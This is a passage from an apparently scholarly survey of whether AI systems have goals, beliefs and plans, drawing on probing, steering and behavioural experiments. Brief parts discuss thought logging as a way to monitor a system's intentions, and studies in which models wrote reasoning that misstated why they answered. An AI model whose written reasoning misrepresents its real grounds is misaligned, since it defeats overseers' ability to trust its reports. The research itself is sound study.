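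The measure gives the mouse a score of 0, because the mouse's choices can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, but reply that every other behaviour in the maze would also score 0, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score here, because the best possible result is the same as the random one and the calculation becomes 0 divided by 0.

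The natural response is to put cheese in the maze. A hungry mouse still wants cheese when there is none, so a score of 0 in a maze without cheese means that the test provides no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues themselves interpret low scores this way. But on this reading, the score describes what a particular test can reveal about the mouse, which is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's view that such a measurement describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it.

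Their other main objection concerns granularity, or how finely we should describe a goal. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the original and extended versions may predict the same behaviour so far.

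A test can usually separate any two of these goals. We could offer the mouse bread, or cheese that it can only eat tomorrow, just as moving the coin in CoinRun separated collecting coins from reaching the end of the level. No series of tests will exclude every alternative, but the same is true of most scientific hypotheses. People's goals have this problem too. Someone who orders a coffee may want caffeine, warmth or a reason to sit down, and offering them tea would narrow down the possibilities.

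Sometimes, though, a system may not have a precise goal. A mouse that has only ever encountered cheddar may have no preference about mozzarella until it smells some. If we described its goal very precisely before then, the precision would come mostly from us.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system won't necessarily help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program couldn't identify a network's task from its weights. This is a reason not to expect a universal detector for goals. It applies less to a method like that of Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activations of one model while it was working.

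Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most measures assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one might move away from it as a bluff, and we can't judge that move without knowing how the other mouse will interpret it. They recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. Applying the measures also requires a simulation that varies the conditions, so the two approaches disagree less than they seem to.

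### What a score would have to include

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does this by specifying what counts as outside the system, which patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look and how the system maintains itself. It compares systems only when these choices match. Critics can still prefer different choices, but they can't object that the score hides the ones it relies on.

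Stating the frame doesn't ensure that a score measures the right thing. Levine places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a scale of agency, and asks what increases along it. He notes that even without a definition, researchers can find tasks that an AI system completes about half the time and measure how long they take a skilled person. For software tasks, this time rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The measure shows how much the systems can get done, but not what a system would do if its instructions conflicted with its training.

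*Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes a scheme from Chiappetta and Mahari that addresses the question more directly. The scheme grades a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 3, for keeping a goal despite distractions and moderate disturbances. However, the robot with the stored route would resist distraction very well and still take Anna's letters to the wrong place. Persistence is evidence of a goal only if the system changes its actions when the old ones stop working.

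To show that the travel agent has the goal of getting a ticket, a score would therefore have to specify that outcome and a rival, such as producing a reply that satisfies the user. Researchers would need simulated trips on which the two goals would lead to different actions. For example, an airline's website could display a confirmation page without issuing a ticket. If the agent detects that no ticket number has arrived and books again, that supports the first goal, while congratulating the user supports the second. Researchers would also have to check that the agent can recognize a ticket number, since otherwise it could have the goal of getting a ticket but fail to detect that it doesn't have one.

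With enough such tests, the researchers could report that the agent pursues tickets rather than replies that satisfy the user in, say, 45 of 50 trips, and list the conditions they varied. An interpretivist could reasonably take that as an answer. Someone who thinks a system's own goals must come from its need to maintain itself could accept every result and still say the goal belongs to the user.

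## Does the system have beliefs?

A thermometer in a 22-degree kitchen reads 31 degrees because the sun is shining on it. Nobody would say that the thermometer believes the kitchen is hot, but a visitor who trusts the reading might believe it and then open a window, put the butter in the fridge and decide against lighting the oven. If the visitor notices the sunlight, they will lose both the belief and their reason for doing any of these things.

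The thermometer carries information about temperature, but it has nothing to combine that information with, and the reading has no effect until someone looks at it. It is also unclear whether the thermometer can be wrong. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, under normal conditions, the state guarantees it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nothing can carry false information in this sense. We can call the reading false only if we say what it is supposed to show, and people decided that when they made the thermometer.

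A language model is a better candidate for having states that can be false. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have set for a system to represent the world. Its internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the process of selection.

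Researchers found that simple probes could recover the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, a family of models trained on text. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given examples of "north" and "east" in small grids of symbols and could then use "south" and "west" correctly, which suggests that it represented how the directions relate to one another.

The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Some models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" couldn't use it in the form "B is A". If a person knew that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal but couldn't name Portugal's capital, their belief would be very odd. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree. They think a believer must represent the world and also be disposed to act on what it represents.

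### One agent and several theories of belief

Park and colleagues' party-planning agent, set in a simulated village, is a useful test case because its design is simple. According to *AI Wellbeing*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, its program kept a file of English sentences describing what the agent had observed. A language model rated the sentences for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. Suppose a neighbour says she would like dancing at the party, and the program adds "My neighbour would like dancing" to the file. Does the agent now believe that its neighbour would like dancing?

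Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor look inside the agent for a state that can be true or false, has effects, and mostly fits common-sense generalisations about belief. The sentence in the file can be true or false, and it can lead the agent to look for a band. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense, and that "their language of thought is English". Adams and Aizawa could object that the sentence has only derived content, like a note on a fridge. A defender might answer that the belief is in the model's activations when it reads the sentence, but then researchers would have to study the activations as well as the file to tell whether the agent has the belief.

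For dispositionalists, belief depends on what the agent would do in various circumstances. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this view, the party agent has the belief if it would hire a band, clear the floor and tell the other guests to bring suitable shoes. Interpretivists would agree, for much the same reasons. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise if the neighbour refuses to dance. If the agent has no experiences, it has only some of a believer's dispositions, so it is a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's theory.

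Functionalists define belief by its role in a larger system, so their verdict depends on where they get the description of that role. David Lewis took it from common sense, including truisms such as "people tend to do what they think will get them what they want." The party agent fits these truisms because its designers built it to. Psychofunctionalists instead take the description from the science of human cognition. If human beliefs turn out to depend on processes that have no counterpart in a language model with a text file, then on this view the agent has no beliefs. Critics call this view chauvinistic because it could also rule out beliefs in intelligent aliens whose brains work differently from ours.

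The agent therefore has the belief, lacks it or is a borderline case, depending on the theory of belief. Its place on the graded scale stays the same, because the theory doesn't affect what the agent senses, how it processes that information or what it does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini emphasise that most of the theories they consider support attributing beliefs to the agent. But several of these theories assume that neither experience nor the details of human psychology matter to belief, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Someone who rejects that assumption can reject all of them at once.

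The same theories also seem to attribute beliefs to characters in a novel whose author carefully works out what each of them would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that such a character is like a marionette. They suggest that a system has no beliefs of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does. The party planner may therefore be the language model's marionette if the model has its own thoughts about what the planner should do next. Strangely, this means the planner has a better claim to beliefs if the model has no such thoughts.

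### Can a system with fixed weights change its mind?

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we have a belief only if we ought to change it when the evidence against it is strong. Since nobody ought to do what they can't do, a believer must be able to change its mind. A language model might seem unable to do this, and so to lack beliefs, because its weights are fixed.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can revise its view within a conversation. The revision is lost by the next conversation, but people forget things too. Helton's argument might still apply to what the weights store between conversations. In that case, a model could have active beliefs that respond to evidence but no standing beliefs, which are the ones held without thinking about them. Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs.

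Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. Pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all affect what a model does, and they may not produce one coherent set of beliefs and desires. Coding agents, which break a large task into parts and revise their plans when tests fail, have strengthened the case for belief since the debate began, but Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open.

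### From beliefs and desires to wellbeing

*AI Wellbeing* goes on to argue that an agent with beliefs and desires may have wellbeing, so that things can go well or badly for it. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, so if the party agent wants a party, a successful party is good for it. On another, knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them, and a system with reliable beliefs might have knowledge. Many philosophers object that nothing can be good or bad for something that isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person's life can improve during dreamless sleep, if something they want comes about. Their opponents can answer that the sleeper is still capable of consciousness. But if that capacity is enough, a creature could have wellbeing without ever having had an experience, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think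 this undermines the reason for requiring consciousness. Philosophers also disagree about what "desire" means. Chris Heathwood holds that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you are genuinely attracted to what you get, and a disposition that merely helps us predict behaviour may not involve any attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that AI wellbeing is likely enough to take seriously, not that they have proved any AI system has it.

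### Four standards for an internal state

To find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely, we can offer them a dollar if the first happens or a dollar if the second does, and see which they choose. This doesn't work well with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards for such a state:

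- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits with the system's other states of this kind. A model that marks "The flight leaves at 6:40" as true should mark "The flight does not leave at 6:40" as false.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as timetables and chemistry.
- Use: it helps to produce what the system writes or does.

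Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though a belief can be false, because they want to explain why models succeed at so many tasks. A state that was usually wrong about the world wouldn't explain that. A state can meet each standard more or less well. A thermostat's sensor, for example, is accurate and has a use, but it covers only one subject and has nothing to be coherent with.

Early attempts to find such a state show why one standard isn't enough. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) recounts how Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probe did well until Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on statements containing "not". It had found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, but a believer has to handle negation too. Marks and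 Tegmark later reported a clearer pattern in larger models, and found they could make a model treat a true statement as false by altering that pattern. Bürger and colleagues found two patterns, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negative.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Altering their activations along the direction that probes found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found a direction that marked truth consistently across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity.

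These results make it hard to argue that language models have nothing like beliefs. But it is less certain what the probes detect. Friedman and Duede point out that in the statements researchers use, a label such as "true" may coincide almost perfectly with "widely believed by experts". Including popular misconceptions, which are false statements that most people believe, would help to separate truth from popularity.

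### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, left the models' internals alone. They reasoned that if a model believes something to a certain degree, a single number standing for that degree should predict how it answers many different questions. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Medicine: whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
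- A social game: whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, judging by what another player has seen and heard.
- Social science: whether people in one condition of a survey experiment gave higher answers on average than people in another.

For every case, the researchers asked each model for sixteen outputs: one probability, two choices among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. One of the decisions was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. Four came with a threshold, four were posed as bets, and four specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

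The last three kinds posed the same problem in different ways. For instance, a model might have to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent, or decide whether to take a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A model that maximises its average result should answer yes in all three cases if it estimates the chance of disease at above 20 per cent, and no if its estimate is lower.

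Smolin and Wilder call the number standing for the model's degree of belief z, which lies between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assumed that:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that. α and β are constants that the researchers estimated for each question. Together they determine the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β also determines how sharply its answers change around that value. If that value is 0.2 and β is 2, the model will answer yes about 17 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 75 per cent when z is 0.3.

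β had to be positive, so a stronger belief could only make "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because if the relation between z and the answers could take any form, one number could encode any behaviour whatever. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, makes the point more generally. We can make sense of anything a system does by attributing strange enough beliefs to it, so the attribution is useful only if we compare the system with what a rational agent would do.

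The researchers estimated the constants from one set of cases, then made predictions about new ones. They estimated z from a model's three judgements of likelihood to predict its thirteen decisions, and from the decisions to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which a model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

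The strongest models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three areas. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions depended only loosely on z. Adding a second number, or allowing a more flexible relation between z and the answers, barely changed the predictions. For the strongest models, predictions also remained accurate when the researchers estimated the constants in two areas and tested them in the third. The probability that one of these models gave when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

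The weaker models' decisions also depended on how a question was framed. They often needed more confidence to bet on something than to act on it in other ways, even when the payoffs were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper compares, showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder think that even some of the weaker models have degrees of belief, but that these don't correspond neatly to probabilities.

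The results are a good answer to the worry about instability, at least for strong models on questions like these, but they don't show that the models differ from an elaborate measuring instrument. Suppose a calculator estimated a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and medical history, then applied sixteen simple rules to the result. One number would predict all its outputs almost perfectly, yet few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. The language models have a stronger claim to beliefs because the same model could also judge werewolves and experiments. But all sixteen questions about a case concerned the same uncertain fact, so the experiment didn't test whether the models combine one belief with another, as the visitor did on noticing the sunlight. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that they studied only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and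 that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

They ran a further test on two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to see whether a model's belief changes as it reasons. For 30 cases in each area, a model reasoned about the question five separate times without having to give a probability. The researchers then asked it for a probability five times from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. A model's weights therefore don't fully determine what it will conclude about a patient, which raises the question of whose belief it is.

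### Beliefs that give way

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily something else would upset them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a claim incompatible with that belief.

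They define the stability of a belief P as:

stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject, whether it believes them or is undecided. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the level of support that counts as belief for that model. If a model doesn't reject 200 other statements, and the probability of P stays above t given any one of 170 of them, the stability of P is 0.85.

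Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities by training probes on the activations of twelve models, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. To estimate the probability of P given x, they gave each model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to the resulting activations. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

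The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This makes it more likely that the measure captures something real about the models, since it came from their activations and predicted their behaviour. However, the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models, and Dies and colleagues admit that this could partly reflect the statements themselves or how they used the probes.

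A high score isn't always a good sign. Anyone who accepts that Oslo is in Sweden should stop believing that it is in Norway, and a system that kept both beliefs would be stable but incoherent. The model in the example would do better to reject the claim about Sweden.

### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Researchers who examine one belief at a time will miss most of what a system thinks, so Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a separate program would read the system's internal states and keep a log of its thoughts. For the travel agent, the log might record a goal of getting the user to Lisbon, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that the train will arrive too late for the early flight, and then a new goal of booking a later flight.

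He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active because a system intends to kill humans or because it intends not to. Similarly, a system that represents banks as often denying loans to a certain group might believe this happens, or it might be trying to make it happen.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible because the list would never end. Anyone who believes that the flight leaves at 6:40 arguably also believes that either it leaves at 6:40 or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones.

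A logging program would also need some way to decide what an internal state is about. Chalmers thinks most theories rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Current methods each capture part of this:

- Causal tracing finds the activations that a model needs in order to complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers have altered a model at the point it identified, so that the model placed the tower in Rome and even advised flying there to see it. But when they began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so they hadn't given it an ordinary belief about where the tower is.
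- Probes usually need separate training for each statement. Feng and colleagues went further by training probes for names, for countries and for the link between them, which together could recover that Greg lives in Italy.
- Sparse autoencoders are programs that separate a model's activations into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. According to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, he thinks they could help to log concepts but rarely capture whole beliefs.
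- Some models write out their reasoning, which is easy to read but often misstates why they gave an answer.

Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He wants the log to cover "generalized" attitudes, which, like his quasi-beliefs, needn't be mental. Even a thermostat could have entries for the current temperature and a goal of 70 degrees Fahrenheit, so we can't tell from a log whether the travel agent's entries are beliefs in the fuller sense.

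### Why a log needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify beliefs from a system's internals alone. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. This acceptance guides what she says in court, fits with her other claims and can extend to many subjects, so a state of this kind could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings, whereas acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. The barrister might accept her client's innocence in court but not when deciding whether to let the client look after her children.

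A probe that separates true statements from false ones can't detect this difference unless researchers also vary the evidence and the stakes. It would also work poorly on a person or model whose beliefs differ from one context to another. For example, someone who knows that a bridge is closed may still set off towards it out of habit.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a problem in neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals over a small area. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede similarly recommend observing language models while varying their training, the wording of requests, the tools available and the earlier conversation.

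Friedman and Duede would mostly set aside whether models have mental states and study what the models do. That may be enough for deciding when to trust a model, but it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. Their argument also doesn't show that behaviour is sufficient for belief, since Block's imaginary lookup machine could behave just as well as a believer without being one.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment already supplies some of the behavioural evidence they ask for. It used bets and penalties to change the stakes while keeping the evidence about each patient the same. For the strongest models, one estimate of likelihood still predicted the decisions. That looks more like belief than acceptance, although hypothetical points may not matter to a model the way her children's safety matters to the barrister.

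Researchers could combine the two approaches to study the travel agent. They could find the activations that seem to encode its belief that the first train arrives at 7:10 and change them to encode 6:10. They would then ask the agent to book a flight, arrange for someone to meet the train and tell the user when breakfast will be possible, with a refundable ticket in some trials and a non-refundable one in others. If all the agent's answers shift by an hour, the activations functioned as a belief about the train. If the agent changes the flight but still sends someone to the station at 7:10, the activations encoded something narrower, such as a rule against booking the early flight.

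## Does the system plan?

Every morning, two navigation apps give drivers the same directions from a bakery to the town hospital. One has a table that lists the turn to take at each junction in town. The other has a map. At each junction, it works out where the possible turns would lead and picks the one that gets the driver to the hospital soonest.

The app with the table can do more than the office robot with the stored route. If the driver misses a turn, the app looks up the next junction and still gets them to the hospital. Someone testing it for goals could start the driver anywhere in town and find that it always directs them towards the hospital. But it isn't planning, because it never works out where a turn would lead.

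A scale of computational complexity wouldn't show which app plans. The table might use more memory than the map, and filling it in probably took a lot of computation. The app with the map does more calculation at each junction, but that takes only a few dozen lines of code. Either app could rank higher, depending on whether the scale counts stored information, total computation or work per decision.

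We can tell them apart by closing a bridge. After both apps receive the closure report, the one with the map sends the driver over another bridge, while the other app's table still contains the old turn. Its makers could add a table for each possible road closure, but a town with 1,000 junctions and 1,500 stretches of road would need 1.5 million entries. Covering every combination of three closures would take more than 500 billion. A real system that handles many unexpected closures is therefore very unlikely to be looking up a stored answer for each one, even if Block's imaginary machine could.

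A single closure is weaker evidence, because an app with a table and a rule such as "if the road is closed, turn round and try the next one" might also get the driver there. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the same turn at a junction can come from deliberation, a stored response or a local rule. Announcing the closure before the driver sets off would be a better test. The app with the map would then direct the driver off the usual route early, whereas the rule would have no effect until the driver reached the bridge.

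An app could also store predictions instead of turns, such as how often drivers who take each turn go on to pass each place in town. Researchers call this a successor representation, and Sion describes it as intermediate between stored responses and planning. If the driver needs the school instead of the hospital, this app can pick the turn that most often leads past the school. But if the bridge closes, its predictions will be wrong until it has recorded enough new journeys.

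### Plans in writing

Plans are easiest to study when a model writes them down. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output, and implicit if it exists only in the model's activations. Other researchers call the implicit kind latent planning. The travel agent plans explicitly if it first writes that it will find out when the first train arrives and then consider only flights that leave at least two hours later.

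Maar and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that found that models of the time were limited at explicit planning. Agents can now carry out much longer projects, such as the sixteen-hour software tasks that Levine describes.

An agent can finish a long project without planning it. A coding agent, for example, can change a program, run its tests and change it again if they fail. With enough attempts, it may produce working software without predicting the effect of any change. Foresight matters more when mistakes can't be undone. An agent booking a trip with non-refundable tickets needs to check that the train connects with the flight before it buys either one.

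A written plan is better evidence, but the model may not be following it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. Maar and colleagues infer that these models had settled on an answer before they wrote the reasoning, so the text resulted from a latent plan. Researchers can test whether a model follows its written plan by editing the plan. If they change "two hours" to "five hours" in the travel agent's plan and the agent then ignores every morning flight, the plan is guiding its choices.

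Kambhampati and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that a model can't reason in a principled way on its own, because it spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the problem is. Writing out a plan partly avoids this limit, since a model that writes a thousand tokens before acting does far more computation than one that acts immediately. The argument is stronger against latent planning. A fixed amount of computation limits how far ahead a network can look, but it doesn't rule out looking ahead.

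### Why reading a future word is not enough

Evidence for unwritten plans has to come from inside the system. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats as the rats approached a difficult choice in a maze. The position represented by this activity moved ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along the other. Sion looked for something similar in a language model by training probes to identify a route that the model had not chosen. In an early version of the test, a probe could succeed by detecting the chosen route and giving the other as its answer. A stricter version removed this shortcut, and the probe was then right 52.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The model may still represent alternatives, since a probe can miss information that is present.

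Probes have often predicted something about text that a model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

The same problem arises with stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories. Another AI model identified more than 23,000 main events in them and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Using a model's activations at the end of one event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. But their clear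 advantage over predictors that used only the text so far was limited to the next event. The probes' success on later events may therefore reflect what the text already suggests, just as a reader who learns that two brothers are fighting over a will can guess that their relationship is about to change.

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if it has an internal state that meets two conditions:

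- **Forward planning:** the state causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later.
- **Backward planning:** the state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model may represent a word in advance without using that representation to choose the words before it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the model could predict "is" without representing the capital's name, so the representation of Austin probably did nothing to produce "is".

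The app with the map compares alternatives, but neither condition requires a model to do so. A best man who has decided to end his speech with a toast to the couple can lead up to it without considering any other ending. A model that meets both conditions has a plan, but it may not have chosen that plan by working out what other plans would lead to.

### Rabbit or habit

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from a rhyming couplet. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

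Maar and colleagues recount that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, which still rhymed. It also changed the words before the rhyme, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

The researchers could make the model end a line with an unrelated word such as "green". Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that inserting a planned word worked in 70 per cent of 25 poems. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Outside researchers also can't repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights aren't public.

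Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model with about two billion parameters, or adjustable values. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation because the model seems to start the line without having selected a rhyme and to select one only at the end.

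One test for planning starts with a feature that promotes a word the model hasn't written yet. Researchers suppress the feature and let the model continue. The feature counts as planning if suppressing it removes the expected word and changes both the next token and at least one other token before the point where that word was expected.

By this test, the same small model did plan some of its answers to programming problems. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The Python solution includes a "1", because Python counts from zero. A feature for this "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma so that it could add the sorting rule. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked.

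Nainani and colleagues tested 60 problems the model could solve and classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. A version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the planned ones, though the planned problems may just have been harder. In one case, this version planned badly. It was preparing for a minus sign that belonged to the wrong formula, and it wrote the right formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign.

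Their test is less strict than Hanna and Ameisen's definition about the words in between. Suppressing a feature might disturb a sentence in many ways, so a change in the earlier words doesn't prove that the original words helped set up the ending.

### An accountant and a couplet

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether planning increases with size. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". It can reliably write "an" instead of "a" only if the coming word, "accountant", affects its choice.

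Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is more common in English. In another task, models could often work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the answer didn't affect the verb before it.

Suppressing the features for words such as "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an", and strengthening them had the opposite effect. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without help. They seem to have the right connections, but too few of the planning features become active. A model could also write "an" without planning if it treated "an accountant" as a stock phrase, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the largest model also succeeded.

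Looking one word ahead is a very modest form of planning, but writing a couplet can involve planning a whole line. The largest model produced an exact rhyme for about 60 per cent of first lines. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

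To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply it while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after a line written for the original rhyme as after one written for the new rhyme, so the earlier words apparently did little to prepare for the ending.

The models usually began the second line of a couplet with little planning, and information about the rhyme in the first line reached the second only near its end. In a few couplets, though, a feature for a particular word became active early enough to shape a short phrase, such as "in the night".

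### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues came to a more generous conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for first lines that rhymed with "pain" and for those that rhymed with "sick". When they added this difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line, most models used the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

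They also found signs of backward planning. They took a finished couplet, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose one that fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. In all 23 models, steering the model towards a different answer at the end of a question also changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

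The two groups disagree partly because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues looked for any influence of a later word on earlier ones, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also asked whether the influence was strong enough for the model to succeed without help. The mid-sized Qwen models wrote "an" more reliably once researchers strengthened the right features, so they would meet the first standard more easily than the second.

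The effect of steering at the last word of the first line also has a simpler explanation than planning. If researchers make the activations at "sick" resemble those at "pain", the model may behave as if the line had ended in "pain". A model that improvises by looking back for something to rhyme with would change its rhyme too. Steering at the line break is a better test, because the line break isn't a word to rhyme with.

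Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the line break with the last word of the first line in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked in most of the models. So most models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there.

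In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced about 90 per cent of the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of poems. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in this model and in the older Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

Jacopin at first reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had a planning site like the one in Claude. In a corrected version, he says that interventions at the line break have no effect in either model. An intervention at the last token of the prompt did work. In his main example, the model was about to write the rhyme at that point, and the intervention raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46 per cent. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvisation if a state matters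 only when the model is about to write the rhyme.

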